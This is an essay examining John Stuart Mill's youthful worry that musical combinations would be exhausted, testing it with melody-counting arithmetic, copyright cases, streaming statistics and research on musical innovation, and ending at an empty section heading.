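# Mill's fear that musical combinations would run out

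## What Mill wrote and why it troubled him

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) was an English philosopher and economist, best known for *On Liberty* and *Utilitarianism*. In a short passage of his posthumous *Autobiography*, he recalls that as a young man he was tormented by the thought that the notes of the scale can be combined in only so many ways, that few of these are beautiful, and that composers had already found most of the beautiful ones. Philosophers, including Nick Bostrom, still return to the passage because similar reasoning might apply to much besides music. A civilisation that lasted long enough could perhaps use up everything it found interesting.

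Mill concluded that there is no room for a long line of composers who each open up a rich new style. It is easy to confuse this with the separate claim that some day there will be no new melody left to write, where a melody is a sequence of pitches, each with a duration.

### The crisis and the recovery

Mill's father, the historian James Mill, taught him at home and started him on Greek at three. In the winter of 1821 the boy first read Jeremy Bentham, who judged laws by the happiness they produce. Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that from then on he had an object in life, "to be a reformer of the world". He congratulated himself on placing his happiness in something distant, where there would always be more progress to make and which "could never be exhausted by complete attainment".

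In the autumn of 1826, in a dull and listless mood, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes in institutions and opinions he was working for came about at once. He found that he would not. Since the goal didn't appeal to him, he could see no interest in working towards it either, and he fell into a depression that deepened for months.

His own explanation drew on the psychology his father had taught him, which held that nearly all our likes and dislikes come from association, as upbringing attaches pleasure to some ideas and pain to others. Mill now thought that the habit of analysis breaks associations that come only from upbringing, and that he had acquired the habit too young. Analysis would leave only the "purely physical and organic" pleasures, and Mill was firmly convinced that those are not enough to make life worth living.

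The gloom began to lift within about half a year, when Mill read a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. In it Marmontel, still a boy, loses his father and resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and concluded that he could still feel. He had relapses afterwards, some lasting months, but none was as bad.

Mill's worry about music arose during this recovery. In the worst period he had gone to music again and again and got nothing from it, so he would have had little reason to mind if it ran out. Then he came to know *Oberon*, an opera by Carl Maria von Weber that had opened at Covent Garden in April 1826, and its melodies gave him "extreme pleasure". They did him good by showing him that he could still enjoy something as much as ever. But the thought that such pleasures wear out, and that the supply of new ones must be limited, spoiled much of the good.

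### The argument

Put in order, Mill's reasoning goes like this:

1. The pleasure of "mere tune" fades with familiarity.
2. To keep it up, a listener needs either intermittence (leaving a tune alone for a while) or a continual supply of new tunes.
3. The octave is made up of five tones and two semitones, and the number of combinations they allow is finite.
4. Only a small proportion of these combinations are beautiful.
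5. Composers have already discovered most of the beautiful ones.
6. So there is no room for a long succession of Mozarts and Webers, each striking out "entirely new and surpassingly rich veins of musical beauty".

The five tones and two semitones are the steps between notes in the diatonic scale. On the white keys of a piano, there are seven steps from one C to the next, five larger (tones) and two smaller (semitones). Mill plainly means the melodies one can make from the notes, although putting the steps together in different orders would, taken literally, give different scales. He does not say how many melodies there are, or whether melodies with the same pitches but different durations count as different, which makes an enormous difference to the total.

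The premises about fading and novelty explain why it would matter if music ran out, and the premises about the octave are supposed to show that it is running out. But the conclusion is about veins, which don't appear in the premises. A vein, in Mill's sense, is a new source of beauty that one composer opens and that then yields many good works. To get from combinations to veins, Mill needs a further assumption, perhaps that a composer can open a new vein only by finding a large stock of beautiful melodies that nobody has used.

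That assumption could be false. A composer might take well-known tunes and do something quite new with the harmony, rhythm or instruments, opening new veins without new melodies. It is also possible that thousands of good melodies remain unwritten but would all sound like more Mozart. So even an accurate count of the remaining melodies would not settle whether Mill was right. His wording is also less gloomy than his mood, because if composers have found *most* of the beautiful combinations, some are left, and a short succession of Webers is still possible.

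Mill's premise about fading is also narrower than it looks. He thought the best effect of music was to excite enthusiasm by raising to a high pitch the elevated feelings a person already has, and that music perhaps surpasses every other art in this. He never claims that repetition wears this effect out. He says only that the pleasure he took in *Oberon* fades, and *Oberon* had helped him "in a much less elevated manner".

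Mill said more about this kind of pleasure in 1869, in his notes to a new edition of his father's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*. In the chapter *The Objects called Sublime and Beautiful, and their Contraries* James Mill had taken it for granted that music owes its whole power of pleasing to association. His son objects that this is among the most disputable parts of the theory. Very much of the pleasure does come from association, which is what people mean by the expression in music. There is also a direct physical pleasure, and it has three sources:

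- the agreeable quality of some single sounds
- the concord of sounds heard together
- certain successions of sounds, or tunes, which delight "the mere sense"

Beethoven, he adds, excels most in expression and Mozart in the physical part.

If the "mere tune" of the *Autobiography* is the tune that pleases the mere sense, then the direct physical pleasure of melody is what fades with familiarity. Mill does not make this connection himself, and he wrote the note some forty years apart from the evenings with *Oberon*, but the fit is close. It would explain why he feared for the succession of Mozart and Weber and did not mention Beethoven. It would also explain why Weber's tunes could move him when so little else did, since on his own theory analysis cannot dissolve a purely physical pleasure.

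Mill's note of 1869 complicates the premise that the pleasure of a tune fades with familiarity. He observes that people often miss the full pleasure at the first hearing, because it depends on remembering the earlier notes while hearing the later ones. Remembering them well enough takes some repetition, and more if the tune is complex or strange. Familiarity therefore increases the pleasure before it diminishes it, and a good melody will bear more hearings than the word "fades" suggests.

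### The early draft and the final text

John M. Robson and Jack Stillinger's edition of Mill's *Autobiography and Literary Essays* prints an early draft and the final text on facing pages. Robbins (1981), in *Mill's Autobiography, Literary Essays*, dates the draft to late 1853 and early 1854 and the revision to 1861, so even the draft records a memory more than twenty-five years old.

Two of the changes affect the argument. In the draft Mill wrote only that the pleasure of tune "requires to be fed by continual novelty". When he revised it, he added the words about reviving the pleasure by intermittence but left his conclusion unchanged. The addition weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. If only novelty can sustain the pleasure, a finite stock of melodies must eventually stop pleasing. But if a rest also works, a listener with a large enough stock can cycle through it indefinitely,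 because the first tunes will be fresh again by the time he returns to them. How well this works depends on how quickly a tune recovers, which Mill doesn't discuss.

The other change is that Mill inserted "it seemed to me" into the claim that most of the beautiful combinations must already have been discovered. He states without that hedge, in the present tense and in his own voice, that the combinations are limited and that few of them are beautiful, and he calls it "quite true" that the pleasure of mere tune fades. The mature Mill apparently still believed most of the premises, but he attributed to his younger self the estimate of how much composers had already used, and probably the conclusion that followed from it.

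This fits the revision as a whole. Robbins counts about 2,600 differences in wording between the draft and the revised text, and finds that Mill now looked at his life with "increased detachment". In 1861, for instance, he added a comparison between his state in the autumn of 1826 and that of a Methodist convert newly struck by a conviction of sin.

### Laputa and the flaw in life

Mill admits that his worry may remind readers of the philosophers of Laputa, who feared that the sun would burn out. Laputa is a flying island in Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), and its inhabitants think about little except mathematics and music. The loss of the sun is one of several astronomical disasters they fear, because it spends its rays every day with nothing to feed it. They ask after its health each morning, sleep badly, and do not enjoy "the common pleasures and amusements of life".

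The joke is that Mill, like the Laputans, had let a calculation about the distant future ruin a pleasure he was having at the time. It may also contain a second criticism. Swift says the Laputans are strangers to imagination, fancy and invention and have no words for them, which is a fair criticism of anyone who tries to work out the future of music by counting intervals. But Mill mentions only their fear about the sun, so he may not have intended this. The comparison is also a little unfair to his younger self, because the Laputans feared something far off, whereas Mill at about twenty thought that most of the stock of musical combinations had already been used up.

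Although Mill jokes about the worry, he also says it was connected with the best feature in his character and the only good point in a distress he otherwise calls egotistical. Even at his most miserable he thought about the destiny of mankind, and he felt that whatever was wrong with his own life "must be a flaw in life itself". He wondered whether, if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and physically comfortable, the pleasures of life would still be pleasures without struggle and privation to keep them up. This extended to everyone the question he had asked about himself in 1826.

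Mill does not explain how music comes into this. Presumably a reformer who wonders what people will live for once the great evils have gone will look for pleasures that do not depend on those evils. Music is an obvious candidate, since nobody has to be hungry or oppressed to enjoy *Oberon*. But if music also stops giving pleasure because there are no new tunes, the reformed world loses one of the few things people might have lived for. This problem is separate from the risk that food will be less enjoyable when nobody is ever hungry. Solving one may not solve the other, because a tune may lose its charm from being heard too often.

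Mill's step from his own life to life in general is surely the weakest in the passage. He traces the crisis to a peculiar education, which had made him analytical before his feelings were strong enough to stand it. If he is right, the flaw lay in his upbringing, and people who grow up differently need not share it. He added in 1861 that many others had probably been through something similar, but he still held that his education had given his case "a special character".

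Mill wrote that his dejection must continue unless he could see some better hope for human happiness in general. He eventually found that hope in poetry. At his lowest he had read all of Byron, but met only his own complaint, that of a man who has worn out every pleasure and supposes that life must be vapid for anyone who has its good things. In the autumn of 1828 he picked up Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity. Their scenery helped, since he loved mountains. In a passage he later cut from the draft, Mill describes how a summer evening's walk by the Thames had lifted a relapse only a few months before. The poems helped him more by expressing states of feeling "under the excitement of beauty". In them he found a joy that all human beings could share, that "had no connection with struggle or imperfection", and that every improvement in people's physical or social condition would make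 richer.

That directly answers the fear about a reformed society. Wordsworth helped less directly with the fading of pleasure. In the ode "Intimations of Immortality", Mill found that the poet, too, had felt the first freshness of youthful enjoyment pass, and had looked for compensation and found it. Mill therefore maintains that one can do without the freshness, and that there is "real, permanent happiness in tranquil contemplation". He does not claim that the new pleasure stays fresh. If he is right, constant novelty is needed only for mere tune and pleasures like it, and human happiness does not depend on the supply of melodies. This argument does not address the claims about the octave.

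This evidence is one man's testimony, and Mill is candid about its limits. He admits that for a long time he valued Wordsworth by what the poems had done for him, and he calls Wordsworth the poet of "unpoetical natures". He also could not really test whether this happiness would survive the end of struggle and privation, since England in 1828 still had plenty of both. But he did recover, gradually and completely, and he reports that the habitual depression never came back.

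## How many melodies are possible

Whether the combinations of notes are few is partly a matter of arithmetic, and Mill gives no calculation. Reading Wordsworth lifted his spirits a great deal, but it has no bearing on this question.

Taken literally, Mill's remark about five tones and two semitones allows only 7!/(5!2!) = 21 orders, because choosing which two of the octave's seven steps are semitones settles the order of all seven. Seven of these are the white-key scales of a piano, one starting on each note from A to G. Another seven come from starting on each note of the rising melodic minor scale, and the last seven put the two semitones side by side, which Western music rarely does. But these are scales, and a composer can write any number of tunes in just one of them.

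### Counting sequences of pitches

To count tunes, suppose a composer chooses each of *n* notes from *k* pitches and may use a pitch more than once. There are *k* choices for each note, which makes *k*^*n* possible sequences. Mill is right that there are not many very short tunes. For example, three pitches give 3^5 = 243 five-note sequences, a case taken from All the Music's *FAQs*, which explain a project to generate every melody by computer. But each further note multiplies the total by *k*, so it soon becomes very large.

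Counting the upper octave, a major scale has eight pitches and the chromatic scale has thirteen. The table gives the number of sequences for three cases and how long each set would last if the world produced 100 million new ones a year without repeating any.

| Pitches | Notes | Sequences | Time to use them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 68,719,476,736 | about 690 years |
| 13 | 12 | about 2.3 × 10^13 | about 233,000 years |
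| 13 | 24 | about 5.4 × 10^26 | about 5.4 × 10^18 years |

All three counts ignore durations, so they cover pitch sequences rather than full melodies. If each of the twelve notes in the first row can have one of four durations, the total grows by a factor of 4^12, or about 17 million, and the set lasts 11.5 billion years instead of 690. Harmony adds further choices, and All the Music counts 5^9 = 1,953,125 ways to fill nine places with five chords. A composer could try any of them under any tune, though many would clash. Timbre and performance vary continuously, so such counting hardly applies to them.

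The counts are also too high in one respect, since a tune and the same tune sung a semitone higher are counted as two sequences. This makes little difference. Counting each twelve-note sequence drawn from thirteen pitches only once, whatever pitch it starts on, still leaves 13^12 − 12^12 sequences, about 62 per cent of the total.

Mill could have found such large numbers in *Harmonie universelle* (1636), in which the French friar and mathematician Marin Mersenne counted melodies almost two centuries before Mill heard *Oberon*. Mersenne asked how many songs one can make from a given number of different notes, using each note once. The answer is 720 for six notes, 40,320 for eight, and 22!, or about 1.1 × 10^21, for the twenty-two notes of three octaves. His rule excludes nearly every real tune, since real tunes repeat notes. Allowing repeats raises the figure for eight notes from 40,320 to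 8^8, or nearly 17 million.

### Generating the melodies

In 2019 the lawyer and musician Damien Riehl and the programmer Noah Rubin began to write all these sequences to disk. They took the method from password attacks, in which a computer tries every string of characters in turn. Riehl (2024) explains in *AI, Originality, and Creativity* that the program starts with do-do-do-do, goes on to do-do-do-re, and continues until it has written every sequence. It wrote 300,000 melodies a second, so the 68.7 billion sequences in the first row of the table take less than three days.

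Riehl and Rubin wanted to protect songwriters from copyright claims. A court had found that George Harrison subconsciously copied "My Sweet Lord" from a song by the Chiffons, and Riehl thought that with so few melodies available, songwriters were bound to hit on the same ones by accident. He and Rubin therefore gave up their rights in everything the program produced. They argue that anyone can now use these melodies, either because the copyright has been waived or because a melody can't be copyrighted at all.

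This purpose also helps explain the size of the set. Riehl (2020), in *Copyrighting All The Melodies To Avoid Accidental Infringement*, says that they first considered the whole piano keyboard, then the two octaves of the voice, and settled on a single octave because pop music is what people sue over. They chose a length of twelve notes after looking at how musicologists distinguish a short motif from a longer melody. They then checked songs that had led to lawsuits or threats of them, and found that the disputed melodies fitted within these limits. These are sensible choices for a lawyer, but they make the set small. "The Star-Spangled Banner", for example, does not fit because it covers an octave and a half.

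Later sets cover the chromatic octave and a range of thirteen major or minor pitches, both with ten-note melodies. All the Music's program, *atm-cli*, takes a list of pitches and a length, but no durations. Riehl says they added silence as one more "note" to account for rhythm. With twelve places and eight pitches, that would raise the count from 8^12 to 9^12, or about 282 billion. However, this method only captures rhythms that fit a grid of equal places, and it does not distinguish a held note from a repeated one.

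The total has now reached 471 billion, and Riehl, in *471 billion melodies*, calls this "effectively every melody that has ever been written", along with every one that ever can be. The project's own FAQs make a narrower claim, that the total covers nearly all popular melodies and the vast majority of chromatic ones. When people point out a gap, Riehl replies that he can always generate another set, and he has invited volunteers to extend the work to the entire keyboard. In practice they couldn't finish, because a piano's 88 keys allow 88^12 twelve-note sequences, which the program would need about 23 billion years to generate at 300,000 a second.

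### How fast new music appears

Riehl also says that the world is running out of melodies. In his 2024 lecture he put the number of songs on streaming services at 375 million, soon to be 450 million. He assumed ten melodies per song, so 450 million songs would contain 4.5 billion melodies. Even if no two were alike, they would be only 6.5 per cent of the 68.7 billion in his smallest complete set. He adds that many of the 68.7 billion sound awful and far fewer are listenable, which is Mill's premise about beauty, but he does not estimate how many.

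The assumed rate of 100 million new melodies a year is more than twice the number of tracks by which streaming catalogues grew in 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), which uses data from the company Luminate, reports that the services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025, 37.9 million more than a year earlier. Luminate's own *2025 Year End Music Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100,000 new recordings a day.

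AI has since raised the figure. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported in April that the service was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. If that was 44 per cent of the total, about 170,000 tracks were arriving daily, or 62 million a year. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that by October the number of AI-generated tracks had grown to nearly 90,000 a day, and that they made up more than half of all deliveries on peak days.

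The figure of 100 million new melodies a year is somewhat high if each track contains one, but much too low at Riehl's ten per track. With ten per track, the April figures would mean about 620 million melodies a year. That rate would exhaust the eight-pitch set in roughly 110 years and the thirteen-pitch set, for melodies of the same length, in about 38,000.

These rates probably exaggerate how quickly melodies get used up. Many uploads are covers, remixes or live versions of existing songs. And Mill worried about tunes losing their charm through familiarity, which cannot happen to a tune nobody hears. Music Business Worldwide reports that almost half of the 253 million tracks had fewer than ten streams in 2025. Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, which judged up to 85 per cent of those streams fraudulent in 2025.

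The assumption that nobody repeats a melody is also unrealistic. If composers picked sequences from the eight-pitch set at random, 690 years of work at 100 million a year would cover only about 63 per cent of it, because they would repeat themselves more and more often. Finding every sequence would take about 17,500 years. Real composers return to the same few patterns rather than picking at random, so the unusual sequences would take even longer to run out.

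Growth makes far more difference. If output starts at 100 million a year and rises by 10 per cent annually, the 690 years in the table shrink to about 45, the 233,000 to about 106, and the 5.4 × 10^18 to about 430. Deezer's count of AI-generated tracks rose by about a fifth in the six months to October 2026, so 10 per cent a year is not an absurd assumption for the near future, though it is for four centuries. By then the world would be producing about 5 × 10^25 melodies a year, which is more than five million billion for each of ten billion people. The long times in the table therefore depend on a steady rate, but shortening them very much would require far more music than anyone could listen to.

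### When two melodies count as the same

The best case for thinking that melodies are scarce comes from similarity. A listener who knows a tune will not be much refreshed by a version with one note changed. Suppose, then, that two sequences in the eight-pitch, twelve-note set count as the same if they differ in at most two places. Each sequence now covers:

- itself
- 12 × 7 = 84 sequences that differ in one place, since any of the twelve notes can change to any of seven other pitches
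- 66 × 49 = 3,234 sequences that differ in two places, since there are 66 pairs of places and 7 × 7 ways to change both notes

That makes 3,319 in all. Dividing 68.7 billion by 3,319 gives about 20.7 million, so it would take at least that many well-spaced melodies to leave nothing new in the set. At 100 million melodies a year, that would take less than eleven weeks.

The figure of 20.7 million melodies is a lower bound. That many would cover every sequence only if their neighbourhoods did not overlap, and composers do not space out their tunes that way. If they chose melodies at random, they would need about 520 million before they could expect only one sequence to remain uncovered, which would still take only about five years. In practice they would leave large gaps, because they cluster around the patterns that people like.

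The tolerance of two notes has some basis in an actual court case. A jury awarded $2.8 million against Katy Perry over a melody in "Dark Horse," though Riehl points out that its last two notes differ from those in the song she was accused of copying. The judge later threw out the verdict, ruling that the musical elements in question were too common for anyone to own. Riehl had found the contested melody 8,128 times in his first dataset.

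However, counting changed notes is a crude measure of what people hear. Changing only the last note can spoil a tune or turn it into something else, yet listeners still recognise a tune at once when every note is moved up a step. People can also take the same pitches for different tunes. All the Music gives the example of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" and the alphabet song, which many people are surprised to learn share a melody in different rhythms.

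The result also depends heavily on length. With the same proportion of changes allowed, now four notes, each thirteen-pitch sequence of twenty-four notes covers about 224 million others. Exhausting the set would still take at least about 2.4 × 10^18 sequences, or 24 billion years at 100 million a year. Similarity can make short pop melodies scarce, but not long chromatic ones unless listeners overlook far larger differences than this.

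### From melodies to all recorded sound

In *Is Music Infinite?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Mermikides (2024) finds All the Music's claim to completeness unconvincing for a different reason. The files contain only piano pitches, without harmony or timbre, and they leave out what performers do with a tune. His example is "Kaval Sviri", as sung by the Bulgarian State Television Choir. Its top line may well be in the files, but the voices and harmonies that make it so moving are not.

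The All the Music project accepts most of this criticism. It says in its FAQs that a song is far more than its melody, and that it deals only with melody because its concern is lawsuits. The criticism applies more strongly to Mill, who inferred a limit on new kinds of musical beauty from a limit on tunes. Mermikides also offers evidence that composers can do a lot with shared material. In a set of 2,715 hit songs, researchers found 146 that use one four-chord loop and another 186 that use the same loop but start at a different point in it. Mermikides prefers to see this as hundreds of songs developed from one small pattern, rather than as a shortage of ideas.

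He counts recordings instead, to include everything the melody counts omit. A CD stores sound as 44,100 measurements a second for each ear, and each measurement is sixteen binary digits long. He puts the contents of a 74-minute disc at about 5.2 billion digits, which gives about 2^5,200,000,000 possible CDs. (His sampling figures give about 6.3 billion digits, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) These CDs include every performance of every piece that fits on a disc, even pieces nobody has written yet.

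The number of possible CDs is finite, but it has about 1.6 billion digits. Mermikides imagines each CD as a grain of sand, with enough grains to fill the observable universe. Each grain then stands for another universe full of sand, and one has to repeat this step millions of times to get near the total.

Nearly all of these discs would play as noise, because a random string of digits sounds like hiss. Many of the rest would be near-copies of each other. Changing only the last digit of any or all of the measurements in a recording of Beethoven's Ninth gives about 2^325,000,000 versions, and hardly anyone could tell them apart. Mermikides argues that even if only the minutest fraction of the discs held real music, the number would be practically infinite. He is right for most fractions that people would call minute, since dividing the total by a googol (10^100) removes only a hundred of its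 1.6 billion digits. But nobody knows how small the fraction is, and versions of the Ninth that sound alike would have given Mill nothing new to hear.

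## How much of the good music has been found

Large totals of possible combinations neither refute nor support Mill's premises that few combinations are beautiful and that composers had already found most of the beautiful ones.

### The good fraction

Even if only a tiny proportion of possible tunes are good, there can still be a vast number of good ones. Suppose that at each point in a tune, only three of the thirteen pitches in the chromatic octave would sound good, given the notes before. There would then be 3^24, or about 282 billion, good sequences of twenty-four notes, although they would make up only about one in two million billion of all such sequences. The table ignores durations and assumes that composers find 100 million new good sequences a year.

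| Pitches that work at each point | Good 12-note sequences | Good 24-note sequences | Time to use up the 24-note ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | about two months |
| 3 | 531,441 | 282 billion | about 2,800 years |
| 4 | 16.8 million | 2.8 × 10^14 | about 2.8 million years |

In every row, fewer than one sequence in a million is good, so Mill's premise that few combinations are beautiful holds. But we can infer almost nothing from that premise about how long the good ones will last. The model is crude, because a tune can be acceptable at every note and dull as a whole, though a better model would still need an estimate of how choosy listeners are.

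Nobody can say how much of the good music has been found without a theory of what listeners like. Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, compared American chart hits from 1960 to 2010 with random samples of other songs and found that the hits cluster more tightly around average complexity. This fits the idea that people like moderately complex music best. But both groups consist of songs that somebody thought worth recording, so the comparison can't show what proportion of unwritten melodies would please anyone.

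Experience also changes which melodies listeners find too complex. As *Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* (2026) points out, people who have heard a lot of unpredictable melodies with wide leaps may find them less complex than newcomers do. If so, the proportion of the octave's combinations that sound good can grow as listeners get used to harder music, and presumably shrink as they get bored with easier music.

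### Coincidence and copyright

American judges have come close to restating Mill's premise. In the Second Circuit's *Darrell v. Joe Morris Music Co* (1940), a songwriter complained that a later song used the same eight-note sequence as his own. Both songs repeated the sequence so often that it made up most of each. The appeal judges agreed that the songs sounded so alike that copying seemed almost inevitable, but they upheld the finding that nobody had copied. The earlier song had sold only 1,500 copies, the composer accused of copying denied having heard it, and several older pieces contained much the same theme. The judges wrote that although the notes of the scale can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, "only a few are pleasing", and far fewer suit "the infantile demands of the popular ear".

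The judges gave no estimate, and the evidence before them was a coincidence, which is a poor guide to how much of a set remains unused. Among 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday, though most dates are unused. Similarly, if composers picked at random from the 68.7 billion twelve-note sequences possible with eight pitches, they would have an even chance of a match after about 309,000 melodies, less than 0.0005 per cent of the set.

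Ed Sheeran made a similar argument in 2022, after winning a case over "Shape of You". RNZ (2022) quotes him as saying that coincidence "is bound to happen" with 22 million songs a year and only twelve notes. He is right about coincidence. If 22 million songs each had one melody drawn at random from the same set, about 3,500 pairs would match, but the songs would use only 0.03 per cent of the melodies. Real songwriters must match each other far more often, because they share habits and training, so their matches are even weaker evidence of how many melodies remain.

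In another case against Sheeran, a company that owns part of the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" claimed that "Thinking Out Loud" had copied that song's chord progression and harmonic rhythm (the timing of the chord changes). Judge Louis Stanton of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the claim in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2023). At least twenty-nine songs had used the progression before Gaye's, and at least four, including "Downtown", had combined it with virtually the same harmonic rhythm. Stanton reasoned that composers have a limited number of notes and chords, and even fewer pleasing ways to combine them, so protecting this combination would give one owner a monopoly over a basic building block of music.

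The appeal court agreed in 2024. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024), it also found that the two songs have different melodies. So the case is an example of songwriters getting new tunes out of old chords, even though Stanton's reasoning sounds much like Mill's.

In Spider Robinson's short story "Melancholy Elephants" (1982), a woman tries to persuade a senator to stop a bill that would make copyright perpetual. She argues that artists discover combinations rather than create them, that people can tell only a finite number apart, and that later artists will eventually have nothing left to use if every discovery has an owner forever.

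Long copyright does make melodies scarce sooner. If each melody stayed protected for 95 years, the American term for works made for hire, and 100 million new ones were written a year, 9.5 billion would be under copyright at any time, about 14 per cent of the eight-pitch set. Under perpetual copyright, none would ever become free to use. If protection also covered every sequence within two notes of an existing melody, the whole set could be protected within weeks.

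However, this danger depends on courts treating every match as theft, which the judges in *Darrell* refused to do. It also differs from Mill's problem, because a tune that copyright stops a composer from using is still just as fresh to someone hearing it for the first time.

### Four chords and simpler tunes

Pop music offers more systematic evidence of crowding. Mermikides took his figures on the four-chord loop from Richards's *Tonal Ambiguity in Popular Music's Axis Progressions* (2017), a study of Billboard's year-end charts from 1990 to 2016. In C major the loop runs C, G, A minor, F, and a songwriter can start it on any of these chords. The 146 songs that start it on C and the 186 that start it elsewhere make up about 12 per cent of the songs on those charts. Richards counted a song again if it returned in a second year's chart, so the share of distinct songs may differ slightly.

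The loop was fairly uncommon in the early 1990s, peaked between 2008 and 2012, and then declined. Richards also argues that the melody strongly affects how the loop sounds. When the loop starts on A minor, the chords leave it unclear whether the key is major or minor, and the melody makes it sound more like one or the other. In the verses of Sarah McLachlan's "Building a Mystery" (1997), he hears six different settings of the same four chords. The large number of songs that share the loop is good evidence that songwriters copy what works, but rather weak evidence that they have run out of alternatives.

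The melodies of the biggest hits have also become simpler. Hamilton and Pearce (2024), in *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody*, analysed 1,131 hand-transcribed melodies from the top five American songs of each year from 1950 to 2023. Among other things, they measured how hard it is to predict the next pitch or the rhythm, then looked for abrupt changes. They found large drops in complexity in 1975 and 2000, and weaker evidence of another in 1996.

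| | 1950–1974 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between successive notes | 2.3 semitones | 2.0 semitones |
| Range containing two-thirds of the pitches | about 7 semitones | 5.5 semitones |
| Notes per second | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Chart melodies have become simpler, which is the opposite of what a shortage should cause. There are far fewer simple melodies than complex ones, so the simple ones should run out first, and songwriters should then turn to complex ones.

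Faster melodies also allow more variety. At the earlier rate, ten seconds of melody contain eighteen notes, which with eight possible pitches allow about 1.8 × 10^16 sequences, ignoring durations. At the later rate, ten seconds contain twenty-eight notes, which allow about 6 × 10^21 sequences even with only six pitches.

Outside pop, trends in complexity vary by genre. *Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science*, a 2025 study, reports that complexity declined in classical music, rose and then fell and levelled off in jazz, and stayed about the same on average in other genres. Its proposed explanation is that new technology has let more people compose and has favoured simpler genres, which doesn't involve a shortage of new musical combinations.

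Researchers also disagree about whether pop has become less varied. Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012) found in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* that pitch transitions had become more restricted and timbres more uniform, but Parmer and Ahn found that hits were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than fifty years earlier. In *On computational approaches to Pop music culture*, a survey of this research, Flexer (2026) warns that findings depend heavily on how researchers choose their songs, and that one widely used dataset contains selected measurements of each recording but no audio.

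### Innovation as mining

A large stock of unused melodies would not show whether new kinds of musical beauty remain to be found. In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Holden Karnofsky asks why nobody seems to have surpassed Beethoven in about 200 years, although the population is far larger and better educated. He considers whether some past culture may have been unusually good at producing innovators, or whether critics may be biased towards the past. He favours a third explanation, that innovation resembles mining: people find the easiest ideas first, so finding new ones at the same rate takes more and more effort.

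His data show that between 1400 and 1950 the number of acclaimed figures in art, literature and music rose, and the number per head of population showed no clear long-term decline. He finds a clear decline only when he divides the number of figures by an "effective population", a rough estimate of how many people had the education and health to produce great work. This ratio is a reasonable measure of how productive innovators are, but Mill claimed there was no room for a long succession of great composers. If great composers keep appearing, the number of others who tried and failed doesn't matter to Mill's argument.

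Karnofsky, in *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, explains how mining could work in art. He defines great art as art that a particular audience considers great. Audiences enjoy a work less if it is too similar to something they know, so each admired work leaves later artists with fewer options. He points out that new versions of software are usually better than the old ones, whereas film sequels are usually worse than the originals, even though their makers can reuse everything that worked.

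This explains scarcity better than Mill does, because it places the limit in listeners' memories rather than in the octave. It also makes the limit less permanent, since a generation that has not heard Weber can enjoy his discoveries as new, whether it hears them in his music or in the work of someone who rediscovers them. Similarly, Karnofsky saw the fantasy film *Willow* as a child, before he knew the stories it recycles, and still instinctively thinks of it as the classic and of other fantasies as imitations. Karnofsky also accepts that old works give artists material, as *Romeo and Juliet* did for *West Side Story*.

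*Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* adds that if one innovator had not published an idea, someone else would have had a chance to come up with something similar. This is plausible for an eight-note theme, as *Darrell* shows, but less plausible for a whole style.

In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, Karnofsky gave more weight to bias among critics after hearing from readers. One reader passed on a comparison of *Rolling Stone*'s lists of the 500 best songs from 2004 and 2021. Both lists put the peak of popular music decades in the past, but the peak was about seven years later in the 2021 list. If the lists measured only quality, the peak should not have moved.

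Other readers suggested that there is now too much good work for critics to take in. Karnofsky thinks this is part of the answer, but he objects that the very best works from a much larger pool of artists should win more acclaim than the old masterpieces, and they do not. I think this objection is weaker than he allows, because the old masterpieces have had centuries to build a reputation.

### New veins since 1826

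Michael Nielsen, another of Karnofsky's readers, objects that a new field can start a golden age. Karnofsky replies that new sciences as important as computer science have become rare. Whether or not this is true of science, many new fields have opened in music since Mill's crisis.

Chopin, Schumann, Liszt, Verdi and Wagner were all under seventeen when *Oberon* opened. Chopin and Schumann had died by 1861, when Mill revised the passage but kept his conclusion. If these composers count as opening rich new veins, and it is hard to see who would if they don't, Mill's prediction had failed before the *Autobiography* appeared in 1873.

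Much of the innovation came from harmony, rhythm and timbre rather than melody. Romantic composers used chromatic harmony so freely that they weakened the listener's sense of a home key. Jazz musicians built a style on new rhythms and improvisation, and the electric guitar gave rock and metal sounds that no earlier instrument could make. Luke Muehlhauser, quoted by Karnofsky, says that once rock existed as a format, musicians innovated "like crazy" within it from about 1965.

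Recording made further new kinds of music possible. Flexer credits the Jamaican producer Lee Perry with essentially inventing remixing and sampling, and hears many of Perry's studio tricks in the Wu-Tang Clan's first album, from 1993. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, analysed about 17,000 American chart recordings from 1960 to 2010 and found bursts of especially rapid change, including one around 1991. Flexer links the sharp rise of an energetic, speech-like sound at about that time to hip-hop. Rapping has rhythm and rhyme but often no tune in Mill's sense, so hip-hop could hardly have depended on a stock of undiscovered melodies.

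A defender of Mill can correctly reply that adding notes to the scale only postpones the exhaustion of melodies, though perhaps for a very long time. The twelve notes of the chromatic scale also allow only a finite number of combinations at any given length. This does not show that veins must run out, because most of these styles did not come from adding notes to a scale. One would also have to show that harmonies, instruments, rhythms and recording techniques run out, which Mill's argument from five tones and two semitones cannot do.

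## Whether a long future would run out of interesting things

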